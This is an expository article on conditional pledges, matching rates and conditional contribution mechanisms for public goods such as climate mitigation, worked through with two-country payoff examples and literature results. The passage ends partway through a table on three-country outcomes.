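# Conditional pledges and matching commitments in commons agreements

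## The free-rider problem and the forms a conditional pledge can take

A conditional pledge is a promise to contribute a stated amount to a shared good only if some condition holds, usually one about what others contribute. In a matching commitment, which is closely related, a party promises a set amount for each unit that others give. Governments have made conditional pledges in climate negotiations, some US states have made them about electoral reform, and charities use a simple version when a large donor offers to match small gifts. The usual purpose is to overcome free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing oneself.

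Free-riding is mostly a problem with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute, such as street lighting, national defence or a stable climate. According to *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a party tends to have an incentive to hold back when its benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, its own contribution costs it more than it gets back, and its decision has little effect on anyone else's. Each party can then reason that it will enjoy the good anyway if the others contribute, and that its own contribution won't be enough to produce the good if they don't. When enough parties reason this way, they all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed.

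David Hume described the free-rider problem in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the whole project stops if he fails to do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each will try to "lay the whole burden on others". Conditional pledges are meant to give larger groups the visible link that Hume's neighbours have between one party's contribution and everybody else's.

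Such a link can do only so much about climate change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the free-rider problem exists between nations that persist over time. The problem between individuals is different because older and richer people today pass most of the costs of their emissions on to people who come later and cannot take part in the bargain.

### A two-country example

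Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, use a model small enough to work through by hand. Each of two identical countries chooses a mitigation rate μ between 0 (no emission cuts) and 1 (no emissions left). Country i then receives

payoffᵢ = 1 − 0.3μᵢ² − 0.36 + 0.18(μ₁ + μ₂)

The 1 is the country's economic output. The term 0.3μᵢ² is the cost of its own cuts, which rises faster as the cuts deepen. Climate damage costs each country 0.36 if neither cuts emissions, and each unit of mitigation by either country reduces each country's damage by 0.18.

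Suppose country 1 considers only its own payoff. A little more mitigation costs it 0.6μ₁ per unit and saves it 0.18 per unit, so it stops where the two are equal, at 0.3. Country 2's choice does not affect this calculation, so 0.3 is country 1's best choice whatever country 2 does. The same reasoning applies to country 2, so both choose 0.3 and each gets a payoff of 0.721. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

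But each unit of mitigation also spares the other country 0.18, which a self-interested government ignores. When both countries' benefits are counted, further cuts are worth making until the marginal cost, 0.6μ, reaches 0.36, at a mitigation rate of 0.6. If both countries mitigate at that rate, each gets 0.748. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change could make one country better off without making the other worse off. The Nash equilibrium is not Pareto-efficient, since both countries would gain by moving together from 0.3 to 0.6.

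| Payoffs (country 1, country 2) | Country 2 chooses 0.3 | Country 2 chooses 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 chooses 0.3 | 0.721, 0.721 | 0.775, 0.694 |
| Country 1 chooses 0.6 | 0.694, 0.775 | 0.748, 0.748 |

If country 1 falls back to 0.3 from the good outcome, where both countries are at 0.6, it saves 0.081 in mitigation costs and suffers 0.054 more climate damage, so its payoff rises by 0.027 to 0.775. Country 2 loses 0.054 without changing its own level. It can recover half of that by falling back too, which returns both countries to a payoff of 0.721.

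An unconditional pledge, a promise to contribute a stated amount whatever others do, does not help here. If country 1 commits to contributing 0.6, country 2 still does best by contributing 0.3, and country 1 ends up with 0.694, the worst payoff in the table. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation that involves AI systems, makes the general point that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-party game with this ranking of payoffs, but an unconditional one is not.

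Suppose each country promises to choose a rate of 0.6 if the average of the two rates is at least 0.6. If both make and keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 0.748. If one withholds its promise, the other is released from its own, and both return to a rate of 0.3, which gives each 0.721. Neither country can get 0.775 any longer, so each is choosing between 0.748 and 0.721.

The model leaves out trade, growth, differences between countries and the slow response of the climate. But it correctly sets the selfish level of effort above zero, which simpler accounts miss. Ian Parry argues in a chapter of *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) that many countries would gain from a significant carbon price even if they ignored the global climate, mainly because burning less coal means fewer deaths from local air pollution. A pledge therefore needs a baseline, a level of contribution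 or emissions to measure it against. In the example, a promise to mitigate at 0.3 is worth nothing to the other country, because it would have had that much mitigation anyway.

### Five forms of conditional promise

The simplest form is a matching rate, the amount a party promises to add for each unit that another party contributes unconditionally. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Guttman, in which parties first announce their rates and then, knowing everyone's rates, choose their contributions. In the climate version in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (Molina, Akçay and colleagues, 2020), a country's total cut is its unconditional cut plus its matching rate times the other country's unconditional cut. If a country has a rate of 0.5 and its partner unconditionally cuts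 10 million tonnes, the country owes 5 million tonnes on top of its own unconditional cut. The rate applies only to the partner's unconditional cut because otherwise each match would set off another.

A pledge with a threshold condition is binding only if total contributions, or the number of contributors, reach a stated level. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) gives the US National Popular Vote Interstate Compact as an example, in which each state commits itself to an electoral reform if enough other states do the same. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) models the same rule. Players first decide whether to join a commitment to cooperate, which forms only if the number who join reaches the threshold. Everyone then acts knowing whether it has formed.

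A conditional commitment function is more general than a threshold pledge or a matching rate. It is a schedule that binds a party to a minimum contribution for every level of contribution by the others. In one example from Heitzig and colleagues, a country offers, among other terms, to mitigate at least 20% if global mitigation reaches 30%, and at least 40% if global mitigation reaches 40%. The schedule can have any shape as long as the minimum never falls when others contribute more. A threshold pledge is a schedule with a single step. A matching rate resembles a sloping line, but it counts only the other party's unconditional contribution, while the function counts everything the other party has committed to contribute.

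*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer may need to commit himself to "a conditional choice", and to Nigel Howard, who in 1971 studied such commitments in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* extends the idea to parties that can contribute any amount.

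*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) notes that with two parties and two possible actions, a pledge can take only four forms: always contribute, never contribute, do what the other does, or do the opposite. Only copying gives the other party a reason to contribute. In larger groups, players can promise to match the average of what the others invest, rounded down. If everyone else has promised this, a player who never invests brings the whole group's investment down to zero and so gains nothing by free-riding. The drawback is that a single party that cannot pay, or does not understand the rule, does the same damage as one that is trying to cheat.

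A uniform common commitment is a single number that binds every participant equally. Cramton, MacKay and their co-editors illustrate it with ten selfish players who have $10 each. Every dollar put in a common pot is doubled and shared evenly, so a player who puts in a dollar gets 20 cents back. If players owe exactly what they pledge, they pledge nothing. If each instead owes only as much as the lowest pledge, a player who pledges $10 can no longer lose money and might double it, so all pledge $10 and finish with $20. Similarly, in the two-country example, if both countries must mitigate at the lower of the two rates they name, neither can do better than to name 0.6.

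A referee enforces the pledges in both versions of the ten-player game, so the improvement comes from the new rule, not stricter enforcement. The rule works this smoothly partly because the players are identical. When one party wants a much lower number than the rest, its pledge lowers everyone else's commitment too. For a real treaty, MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft instead suggest a minimum carbon price that participants set by a super-majority vote. Only countries willing to accept the result would take part.

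The remaining form attaches the condition to a reward that only contributors receive. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard case in 1965, a trade union that offers its members discounted insurance. Climate clubs apply the same idea to countries, usually through trade. In the example, a country gains 0.027 by falling back from 0.6 to 0.3, so losing a membership benefit worth more than that would leave it worse off. This holds whatever the other country chooses, which is not true of any of the other four forms. But someone has to supply the benefit and be able to keep outsiders from enjoying it.

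### Pledges conditional on money or technology

Most of the conditional pledges that governments have made fit none of these five forms. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, found that most developing countries make theirs conditional on international support through finance, technology transfer or capacity building. *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (Climate Policy, 2019) counted 136 such NDCs. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, later counted more than 120 countries whose commitments depended explicitly on financial transfers or on ambitious policy in other countries.

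A pledge of this kind is closer to a sale than to a mutual promise. If both countries in the earlier table start at 0.3 and country 1 alone moves to 0.6, country 1 loses 0.027 and country 2 gains 0.054, so any payment from country 2 between those two amounts leaves both better off. Country 2 does not have to mitigate more itself. This may be a good arrangement, and perhaps the fairer one between a rich country and a poor one, but it does not make the rich country's own emission cuts depend on anything.

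The literature sometimes fails to distinguish conditions about payment from conditions about other countries' efforts. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* cites Pauw and colleagues for pledges that are contingent on others' actions, which is true only if paying counts as an action. Heitzig and colleagues write that very few NDCs use conditionality, and that those few are mostly vague about it. They probably had in mind only conditions about other countries' efforts, which would explain the apparent contradiction with the count of 136 conditional NDCs.

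### Promises, retaliation and announcements

Aklin and colleagues distinguish forward-looking reciprocity, in which a state offers to act if others do, from backward-looking reciprocity, in which states punish a state that has defected, though they add that the two are closely linked. In the example, retaliation means that country 2 sees country 1 fall back to 0.3, loses 0.054, and cuts its own effort in the next period. This requires a next period and a government willing to give up its own climate policy to punish another country. A condition fixed in advance applies from the start, so country 1 never gets the 0.775.

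The Paris Agreement has a looser form of conditional pledge, which Aklin and colleagues call implicit conditionality. Governments can raise their targets after seeing what others have done, but they are not obliged to. In 2010, the European Union made an explicit conditional offer to increase its emissions cut from 20% to 30% if other countries also acted.

The example so far assumes that the countries keep their word. If country 1 has only announced that it will match country 2, it can wait for country 2 to move to 0.6 and then stay at 0.3 itself, and country 2 will expect this. Boadway and colleagues warn that nobody can take commitment for granted, and point to promises that governments did not keep on foreign aid and under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Announcements can still help. *Cooperation in the Climate Commons* (Carattini, Levin and Tavoni, 2019) reports that people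 in laboratory experiments regularly cooperate more when they can talk, even if nothing they say is binding, apparently because they use talk more to reduce defection than to fool each other.

It is harder to say what could bind a sovereign state. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, which Oechssler (2026) marks as very preliminary, assumes that each party can bind itself even though no central authority exists to enforce an agreement. Heitzig and colleagues propose using national law. A parliament would pass a bill containing the country's offer and its conditions, and in many countries citizens or campaign groups could go to court if the government ignored it. Their simulations assumed full compliance, so they do not test this proposal.

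### Four questions for every mechanism

Whether any of these promises changes what parties do depends on four things.

1. Who joins? No one can force a sovereign state to take part, and a rule that works well among its members achieves little if the largest emitters stay outside.
2. How much do they offer? Full compliance with a pledge of 0.3 changes nothing in the two-country example. MacKay and his co-authors compare this to letting drivers choose their own speed limits, where strict policing would slow nobody down.
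3. Can anyone check the condition? A promise to act "if others do their part" leaves room for argument about whether they have. Cramton and colleagues hold that stable cooperation needs efforts that outsiders can compare and reliably monitor, and a carbon price is easier to compare across countries than a collection of targets with different base years.
4. Do the parties comply once the condition holds? The targets that countries set themselves under the Paris Agreement are not legally binding, and Molina and colleagues note that some countries' policies fell short even of modest pledges.

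Solving one problem in an agreement can make another worse. For example, Molina and colleagues cite the economist Scott Barrett's warning that countries that agree to strong enforcement will probably lower their targets to make sure they are never punished.

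## Matching rates: the theory

A matching rate lowers the price of the other party's contribution. If country 2 matches at a rate of 0.5, country 1 gets 1.5 tonnes of reductions for the cost of cutting one. A government that cares only about its own payoff will usually cut more on those terms. Most of the theory is about whether self-interested countries would offer each other rates high enough to reach an efficient outcome when they are free to offer nothing.

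### The two-stage game

Each country i first binds itself to a matching rate mᵢ, which may be zero, and then, knowing both rates, chooses its unconditional cut aᵢ. The countries choose simultaneously in both stages. Country i's extra cut, beyond what it would do without an agreement, is then

Aᵢ = aᵢ + mᵢaⱼ

where j is the other country. When country i cuts one more unit unconditionally, country j has to add mⱼ, so total emissions fall by 1 + mⱼ. Country i therefore pays for only 1/(1 + mⱼ) of each unit by which the total falls. Its own rate does not appear in this price. A country that offers a higher rate makes cuts cheaper for its partner, not for itself, and its reason for doing so is that it benefits from the partner's cuts.

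Economists solve the game backwards. They work out which cuts would follow from every possible pair of rates, and then which rates each country would choose if it foresaw those cuts. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the second-stage choices are best replies to each other after any pair of rates, including pairs the countries don't choose. This rules out bluffs, such as a country threatening to cut nothing when it would want to cut.

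### Matching in the two-country example

In the earlier two-country example, each country mitigates at a rate of 0.3 when left to itself and gets a payoff of 0.721, while both would get 0.748 at a rate of 0.6. With matching, country i's mitigation rate is μᵢ = 0.3 + Aᵢ. As before, a little more cutting costs it 0.6μᵢ per unit and saves it 0.18, but its partner's match now saves it another 0.18mⱼ. It stops where the cost and the savings are equal:

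0.6μᵢ = 0.18(1 + mⱼ), so μᵢ = 0.3(1 + mⱼ)

If both rates are 1, both countries want to mitigate at 0.6, the efficient level, so each needs an extra cut of 0.3. Because each matches the other's unconditional cut one for one, each country's extra cut equals a₁ + a₂. Any unconditional cuts that sum to 0.3 therefore reach the efficient level. Country 1 could make all, half or none of them, and each country would still get 0.748.

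Nothing so far explains why the countries would choose matching rates of 1. Suppose that neither offers to match at first, and that country 1 then offers a rate of 0.5. Country 2 now wants to mitigate at 0.45, so it cuts 0.15 unconditionally, and country 1 must cut half of that, 0.075, in return. Country 1 is already above the 0.3 it would choose for itself, so it adds nothing further. Its payoff rises from 0.721 to 0.746 because its offer led country 2 to cut 0.15 in exchange for half as much from country 1. Having no matching is therefore unstable, since either country gains by making an offer.

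| Matching rates (country 1, country 2) | Mitigation rates | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.300, 0.300 | 0.721, 0.721 |
| 0.5, 0 | 0.375, 0.450 | 0.746, 0.728 |
| 0.79, 0 | 0.489, 0.538 | 0.753, 0.738 |
| 0.79, 0.89 | 0.567, 0.538 | 0.742, 0.752 |
| 1, 1 | 0.600, 0.600 | 0.748, 0.748 |

The best rate that country 1 can offer alone is about 0.79. This gives it a payoff of 0.753, which is more than it gets when both countries match fully. But country 2's best reply is a rate of about 0.89, which raises its own payoff to 0.752 and lowers country 1's to 0.742. Country 1's best reply to that is about 0.94, and the best replies keep rising towards 1.

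The countries stop raising their rates at 1. If country 2 offers a rate of 1 and country 1 offers less, country 1 makes all the unconditional cuts, and both countries still mitigate at 0.6. If country 1 offers more than 1, country 2 makes all the unconditional cuts, and country 1 has to match them beyond the point where this is worthwhile for it. In the actual game the countries announce their rates once and at the same time, so they don't raise them step by step, but imagining that they do helps explain why they would not settle on lower rates.

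### From Guttman to climate agreements

The economist Joel Guttman devised the two-stage procedure. His model in *Understanding Collective Action* (Guttman, 1978) predicts that identical parties with perfect information will supply a Pareto-efficient amount of a public good without coercion. *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* (Guttman, 1982) starts from a simpler version in which only one party makes a matching offer. That party gets the better deal, as country 1 does in the third row of the table, and Guttman objected that the other party would have no reason to accept this. He therefore had both parties announce their rates at the same time.

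The 1982 paper also covers larger groups and people whose demand for the public good rises with income. Without this income effect, as in the two-country example, the equilibrium matching rate for identical parties is one for one in a group of any size. In a group of ten, each party then pays a tenth of the price of every unit. Parties gain less from matching when there is an income effect, and the group supplies less of the good.

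Guttman restricted the parties to a constant matching rate partly to keep the algebra manageable. He also thought it implausible that people would search through every possible form of conditional offer, and cited a calculation that even eight rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma allow about 10⁷⁷ strategies per player. He wanted to explain why people vote or give money to non-commercial radio stations. That explanation is doubtful, because listeners do not announce matching rates to one another before they donate. Later economists mostly treated matching as a procedure that parties could adopt deliberately.

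According to Molina and colleagues, Scott Barrett was perhaps the first to propose matching for greenhouse gas emissions, in 1990. Danziger and Schnytzer in 1991 and Hal Varian in 1994 also showed that voluntary contributions can be efficient if the parties can commit in advance. Varian's compensation mechanism uses money instead of matching. The parties first name the payments for one another's actions, then choose their actions. In the two-country example, if each country received 0.18 from the other for every unit it mitigated, each would count the full benefit of 0.36 and choose 0.6. The payments would cancel out between identical countries, but if the countries were unequal, one would end up paying the other. Molina and colleagues think that countries on bad terms would find it easier to promise each other emission cuts than money.

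Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2009), in *The Efficiency of Voluntary Pollution Abatement when Countries can Commit*, worked out the climate version for countries with different costs and damages. Country 1 can reduce total emissions by one unit in two ways. It can cut unconditionally, which requires 1/(1 + m₂) units of its own cuts, or it can get country 2 to cut and then match, which requires m₁/(1 + m₁). As long as matching requires less, country 1 gains by raising its rate. The two amounts are equal when m₁m₂ = 1, so the equilibrium rates are reciprocals, such as 2 and 0.5.

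Each country's share of the total cut then equals its marginal damage from emissions divided by its marginal benefit from emitting. Economists call such shares Lindahl prices, because each party contributes to the public good in proportion to how much it values a little more of that good. The two identical countries in the example each bear half.

### What holds for unequal countries

For two countries that may differ in both costs and damages, Molina and colleagues proved four things about the matching game:

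- The outcome without any agreement is no longer an equilibrium.
- Every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the same pair of reciprocal matching rates and the same emissions.
- Both countries emit less and are better off than without the agreement.
- The outcome is Pareto-efficient, at least against small changes.

The proof assumes that each extra tonne does more damage than the last. The two-country example has constant damage per unit, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but checking rates above and below 1 directly gives the same answer.

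An efficient outcome in this sense may not be the cheapest one. Suppose a unit of mitigation is worth only 0.09 to country 2, half of what it is worth to country 1, and both countries still have the same costs. Without an agreement, country 1 mitigates at 0.3 and country 2 at 0.15. In the matching equilibrium, country 1 offers a rate of 1.26 and country 2 offers 0.79, and their mitigation rises to 0.54 and 0.34. Country 1 gains 0.017 and country 2 gains 0.011.

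Since both countries have the same costs, their total payoff would be largest if each mitigated at 0.45. But country 2 would then be worse off than with no agreement, unless country 1 paid it. Without such a payment, the countries can't do better than the matching outcome, in which the country that cares more about the climate mitigates more. For this reason, Boadway and colleagues add a third stage, in which countries trade emission quotas after matching. Trading moves cuts to where they are cheapest, and the country that makes them gets paid.

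### The dispute over the earlier proofs

Molina and colleagues built on this work but made two objections to the 2011 journal version, which has the same title. The model treats emissions without an agreement as a fixed number, and at least one country would gain by going below that number even if no other country acted. If the baseline in the two-country example were a mitigation rate of zero, for instance, each country would move to 0.3 on its own, and those cuts would count as effects of the agreement even though matching did not cause them. Molina and colleagues instead used the Nash equilibrium as the baseline, so that every extra cut has to come from the agreement.

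The other objection concerns the proofs. When the product of the two rates is above 1, the second stage can have up to three equilibria. Either country might make all the unconditional cuts, or both might make some, and each might prefer to leave them to the other. A small change in one rate can then switch the countries from one equilibrium to another and make their payoffs jump. The earlier proof takes derivatives as if payoffs changed smoothly. At another step, it may show a country gaining only after both countries have changed their rates, but ruling out an equilibrium requires showing that a country would gain by changing its rate alone. The proof also omits the case where a generous enough match would make a country want to cut without limit.

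These gaps in the proof are serious, but they did not overturn the result for two countries. Molina and colleagues used a different method and found that the earlier paper had identified the right equilibrium. They also concluded that that paper's argument for any number of countries fails, and they had no replacement for it.

### Rates that do not bind

If both countries are free to go back on their rates, the first stage has no effect, and both return to a mitigation rate of 0.3. Molina and colleagues argue that one country would have no incentive to withdraw its rate if the other kept its own, because the other could still respond by lowering its unconditional cut. This holds in the example if the withdrawal comes early enough. If country 2 drops its rate from 1 to 0 before either country has cut, country 2 makes all the unconditional cuts, country 1 matches them, and both still get 0.748.

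The outcome is different if country 2 waits until country 1 has made the whole unconditional cut of 0.3 and then refuses to match it. Country 2 then gets the free-rider's payoff of 0.775, and country 1 gets 0.694. The split of the unconditional cuts doesn't affect payoffs when everyone keeps their word, but it determines who is at risk when someone might not. Countries could reduce this risk by cutting in small alternating steps, but the model can't represent steps because it treats climate policy as a single decision, which Barrett described as "compressing perhaps a century of decision-making into a single period".

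Guttman gave the usual reason for honouring a match, that the parties expect to deal with each other again. A party that reneges gains once, but nobody believes its next offer. He accepted this argument but did not include it in his model. Molina and colleagues rely instead on the rule in international law that treaties bind the countries that join them. They note that some governments refused legally binding targets under both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and infer that governments take binding promises seriously. That is a fair inference, but the same refusals suggest that some governments would also refuse binding matching rates. A conditional promise may be easier to accept, since a country that matches has to cut only if its partner does.

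### Inflated baselines

Both models assume that everyone knows each country's baseline. In practice a country would have some say in its own baseline, and under the equations it has a reason to exaggerate its emissions. The models measure cuts from the baseline, so if the baseline is too high, the country gets credit for cuts it would have made anyway, and its partner has to match them.

Suppose country 2 would mitigate at 0.3 without an agreement but persuades country 1 that the figure is 0.2. If both matching rates stay at 1, country 2 still wants to reach 0.6, which now counts as an extra cut of 0.4. Country 1 must match all of it and ends up at 0.7, well beyond what it would choose. Country 2's payoff rises from 0.748 to 0.766, and country 1's falls to 0.727.

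Country 1 can protect itself only in part by choosing its rate with the false baseline in mind. The equilibrium rates become 0.90 for country 1 and 1.11 for country 2, and the payoffs are 0.736 and 0.759. Country 1 might well sign even if it knows the baseline is false, because 0.736 is better than the 0.721 it gets without an agreement. But if country 2 insisted on a baseline of no mitigation, country 1 would get 0.714 and do better not to sign.

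Total mitigation does not fall in any of these cases, so exaggeration shifts the cost without harming the climate. If both countries exaggerate by the same amount, the effects cancel out, and both finish at 0.6 with 0.748. But each does better by exaggerating whether or not the other does, so an honest country loses. The more serious risk is probably that countries exaggerate by different amounts, or suspect each other of it, and never agree on a baseline.

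A government could also raise its baseline without a dishonest forecast. If it expected to sign a matching agreement, it could delay a coal phase-out that it had already planned. Nobody can check afterwards what a country would have emitted without the agreement. Countries could avoid this problem by measuring cuts from a past year, for which there are records. But emissions in a past year are a fixed number of the kind that Molina's group objected to, and a country whose emissions were falling anyway would receive matching cuts for doing nothing new.

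### Countries with little at stake

In the example, a country's mitigation rate with matching is its selfish rate multiplied by 1 + mⱼ. Matching can therefore strengthen a country's existing incentive to reduce emissions, but it cannot create one. A country that expected no damage from climate change would have a selfish rate of zero, so no matching offer would lead it to cut emissions, and it would have to be paid or penalised instead.

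Whether any country gains from further emissions depends on the damage estimates. Molina and colleagues assume that every country loses. They cite work by Ricke and co-authors in which some countries, including Russia, Canada, Germany and France, gain under one set of assumptions. Under two other sets, every country loses, and these four can be among the worst affected. Kompas and co-authors found that all 139 countries they studied would benefit from complying with the Paris Agreement. The assumption that every country loses is therefore defensible, but a government that believes it would gain from emissions will act on that belief.

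Boadway and colleagues also assume that in the efficient outcome every country cuts its emissions but none eliminates them. With four countries like those in the example, the efficient mitigation rate would be 1.2, which is possible only if they can remove carbon from the atmosphere. Molina's group allows for such removal.

Matching can also lead to inefficient equilibria in which some parties contribute nothing. Buchholz and co-authors found that this often happens in models of public goods with unequal players. Molina and colleagues report that it does not happen in their two-country game, however unequal the countries are.

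### More than two countries

With more countries, the matches a country receives from the others add up. Country i pays 1/(1 + the sum of the rates the others offer it) for each unit of total cuts, so a modest rate from each of many partners can make cuts very cheap. Boadway and colleagues count this as an advantage over take-it-or-leave-it offers of money from one country to another, because several such offers at once would be hard to combine. But in the general form of the game, every country sets a separate rate for every other, so ten countries set 90 rates, and each country has to predict how all the others will respond to them.

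The results for larger groups are therefore more limited. Rübbelke analysed any number of countries but assumed they were identical. He saw a practical strength in the scheme, because countries that turn out to have underestimated the benefits of cutting can raise their unconditional cuts without renegotiating the rates. In 2014, Kawamata and Horita simulated a similar scheme for six countries and regions, using estimated costs and damages, and found that emissions fell substantially. Molina and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists for many unequal countries and whether it is unique. In 2024, Süring and Weikard studied a related question, whether coalitions in matching agreements are stable.

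Partial membership also weakens the scheme. China and the United States together produce about 45% of global emissions, so a matching agreement between the two would leave out more than half. If damage per tonne rises with total emissions, cuts by members make further emissions less harmful, which gives other countries a reason to emit more. This is one form of carbon leakage. Only members of a matching agreement promise not to respond in this way. Molina and colleagues suggest a clause under which the agreement takes effect only once every country has signed. This would protect members from leakage, but it would let any one country block the agreement by staying out.

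## Offers that take effect together: the theory

If a country in a matching agreement makes its unconditional cut first, its partner may then refuse to match it. Another family of mechanisms removes the need for anyone to go first. Each party submits an offer with its conditions, and a fixed rule determines the largest set of contributions that satisfies everyone's conditions at once. Nobody owes anything until the rule has been applied, and the offers whose conditions are met then take effect together.

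### Yes-or-no offers

The simplest version is for all-or-nothing contributions. In Reischmann's *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* (2015), each party files a number k and agrees to contribute if at least k parties do, including itself. In a group of five, filing 1 means "always" and filing 6 means "never". The rule selects the largest number n for which at least n parties have filed n or less, and those parties contribute. Reischmann and Oechssler published this version with a laboratory test in *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (2018).

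Suppose five people have a dollar each, and every dollar contributed is worth 40 cents to each of them. Someone who gives alone gives up a dollar and gets back 40 cents, but if all five give, each finishes with $2. Each person files the smallest total number of contributors, including themselves, at which they will give. If they file 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, there can't be five or four contributors, because only three people filed 5 or less. There can be three, so the three people who filed 3 contribute and finish with $1.20 each, while the other two keep their dollar and finish with $2.20 each.

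Zero contributions would also have satisfied everyone's conditions, since nobody breaks a promise to give "if two others do" when nobody gives. Because the rule selects the largest contributions that satisfy the conditions, people who are all waiting for one another end up contributing.

Reischmann proves that an outcome can be a Nash equilibrium exactly when everyone does at least as well in it as if nobody had contributed. This is a weak result, because it allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. If all five people file 6, nobody contributes, and the only switch that changes anything is to 1. Whoever makes that switch contributes alone and finishes with 40 cents instead of a dollar, so universal free-riding is still an equilibrium.

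### Offers of any amount

In the general form, a party offers to contribute x units if the total reaches y. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, let each party file two such offers. The result takes only addition to find:

1. Assume that every party contributes the most it has offered, and add up the total.
2. Cut any contribution whose condition fails at that total to the highest amount the party's offers still allow, which may be zero.
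3. Add up again, and repeat until no condition fails.

The procedure only lowers amounts, and a cut by one party never makes another party's condition easier to meet. So it never removes a contribution that could have been kept, and it stops at the largest solution.

Conditional commitment functions, or schedules of minimum contributions, work in the same way. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* proves that there is always a single largest solution. If two sets of contributions each satisfy everyone, then so does the set in which each party contributes the larger of its two amounts, because nobody's schedule falls when others contribute more.

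The largest solution is much easier to find, though it is not always the best. *Expressive Negotiation in Settings with Externalities* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) studied a similar negotiation problem and gave an algorithm that finds the largest concession by every party in an important special case. Even in that case, finding the solution with the highest total welfare is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

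### Four countries

Heitzig and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four countries that each pass a law. Country A offers to cut 1 GtC (a billion tonnes of carbon) a year for every 2 GtC of global cuts, up to 10 GtC. B, C and D each offer 8 GtC if global cuts reach 30 GtC. The amounts are only illustrative, since the world's fossil fuel emissions are roughly 10 GtC a year.

The highest offers are 10, 8, 8 and 8, which add up to 34. That is above 30, so the conditions of B, C and D hold. Half of 34 is 17, so A owes its maximum of 10. No condition fails, so all four countries owe their highest offers.

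Without D, the calculation goes differently:

| Round | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total of 26 is below 30, so B and C drop out. A is then the only country cutting, and it has promised half of the global total. Half of its own 10 is 5, half of 5 is 2.5, and so on, until its obligation shrinks to zero.

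When all four countries take part, the total is 4 GtC more than B, C and D asked for. This slack is a weakness because A could amend its law to offer at most 6. The total would still reach 30, and the others would still owe 8 each. A will do this if its last 4 GtC cost it more than they are worth to it. B, C and D could prevent this by asking for 34, but then even a small shortfall by any country would release all three.

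Offers can also concern different kinds of action. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* reconstructs the package deal that seven governments were preparing for their 1978 summit in Bonn. In the reconstruction, the United States reduces oil imports if France cuts tariffs, France cuts tariffs if Germany raises its growth, and Germany raises its growth if Britain cuts tariffs. Britain's concession depends on Japan's, Japan's on Canada's, and Canada's on that of the United States. If the rule starts with every concession in place, no condition fails and the whole package takes effect. If any of these six countries withdrew its conditional offer, only two unconditional concessions would remain, an American one on inflation and currency fluctuations and a Japanese one on the trade surplus.

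The reconstruction needs eight conditions, while the negotiators had made at least 22 separate demands. But Heitzig, the paper's author, chose the conditions afterward to reproduce the known result, so it is unclear whether the governments would have filed them.

### Strong equilibria and the core

In a Nash equilibrium, no government can gain by changing its offer alone, but a group of governments could still gain by changing their offers together. In a strong equilibrium, no group of any size can make all its members better off by changing their offers. The core concerns contributions instead of offers. A set of contributions is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own while every government outside the group fell back to its selfish level.

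Heitzig's main theorem is that the strong equilibria of his mechanism produce exactly the outcomes in the core. To see why, take contributions in the core and let each party file a one-step offer: it will do its part if all the others do at least theirs, and nothing extra otherwise. Now suppose a group changes its offers.

If the group's members still do at least their parts, outsiders contribute no more than before. The group could then gain only if its own members contributed more, which would not hurt the outsiders either. But when contributions are in the core, no such improvement is possible. If some members do less than their parts, all the outsiders drop to their selfish levels, and by the definition of the core the group cannot then make all its members better off.

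The theorem assumes that parties prefer to contribute less themselves, that more from others never hurts them, and that each party's selfish level does not depend on what the others do. The last assumption holds in the two-country example but fails if damage per tonne rises with total emissions, so the theorem does not cover carbon leakage.

The core can also be empty, and then no strong equilibrium exists. Heitzig proves that it is not empty when costs and benefits are separate and each further unit of the good is worth at least as much as the last. Further emission cuts are often worth less, because the first ones prevent the worst damage. This may not matter much in practice, since Chander and Tulkens showed in 1997 that public goods problems often have a non-empty core.

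### Many efficient outcomes

Heitzig gives an example with three unequal countries. Each unit of total mitigation is worth 1 to country 1, 1.5 to country 2 and 2 to country 3. Mitigating q units costs country 1 q²/4, country 2 q²/2 and country 3 q²/3. Country 1 therefore has the lowest costs and benefits least from each unit. The table gives four outcomes, with the countries in order.

| Outcome | Mitigation | Payoffs | Total payoff |
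|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2, 1.5, 3 | 5.5, 8.6, 10.0 | 24.1 |
| In the core | 6, 4.5, 9 | 10.5, 19.1, 12.0 | 41.6 |
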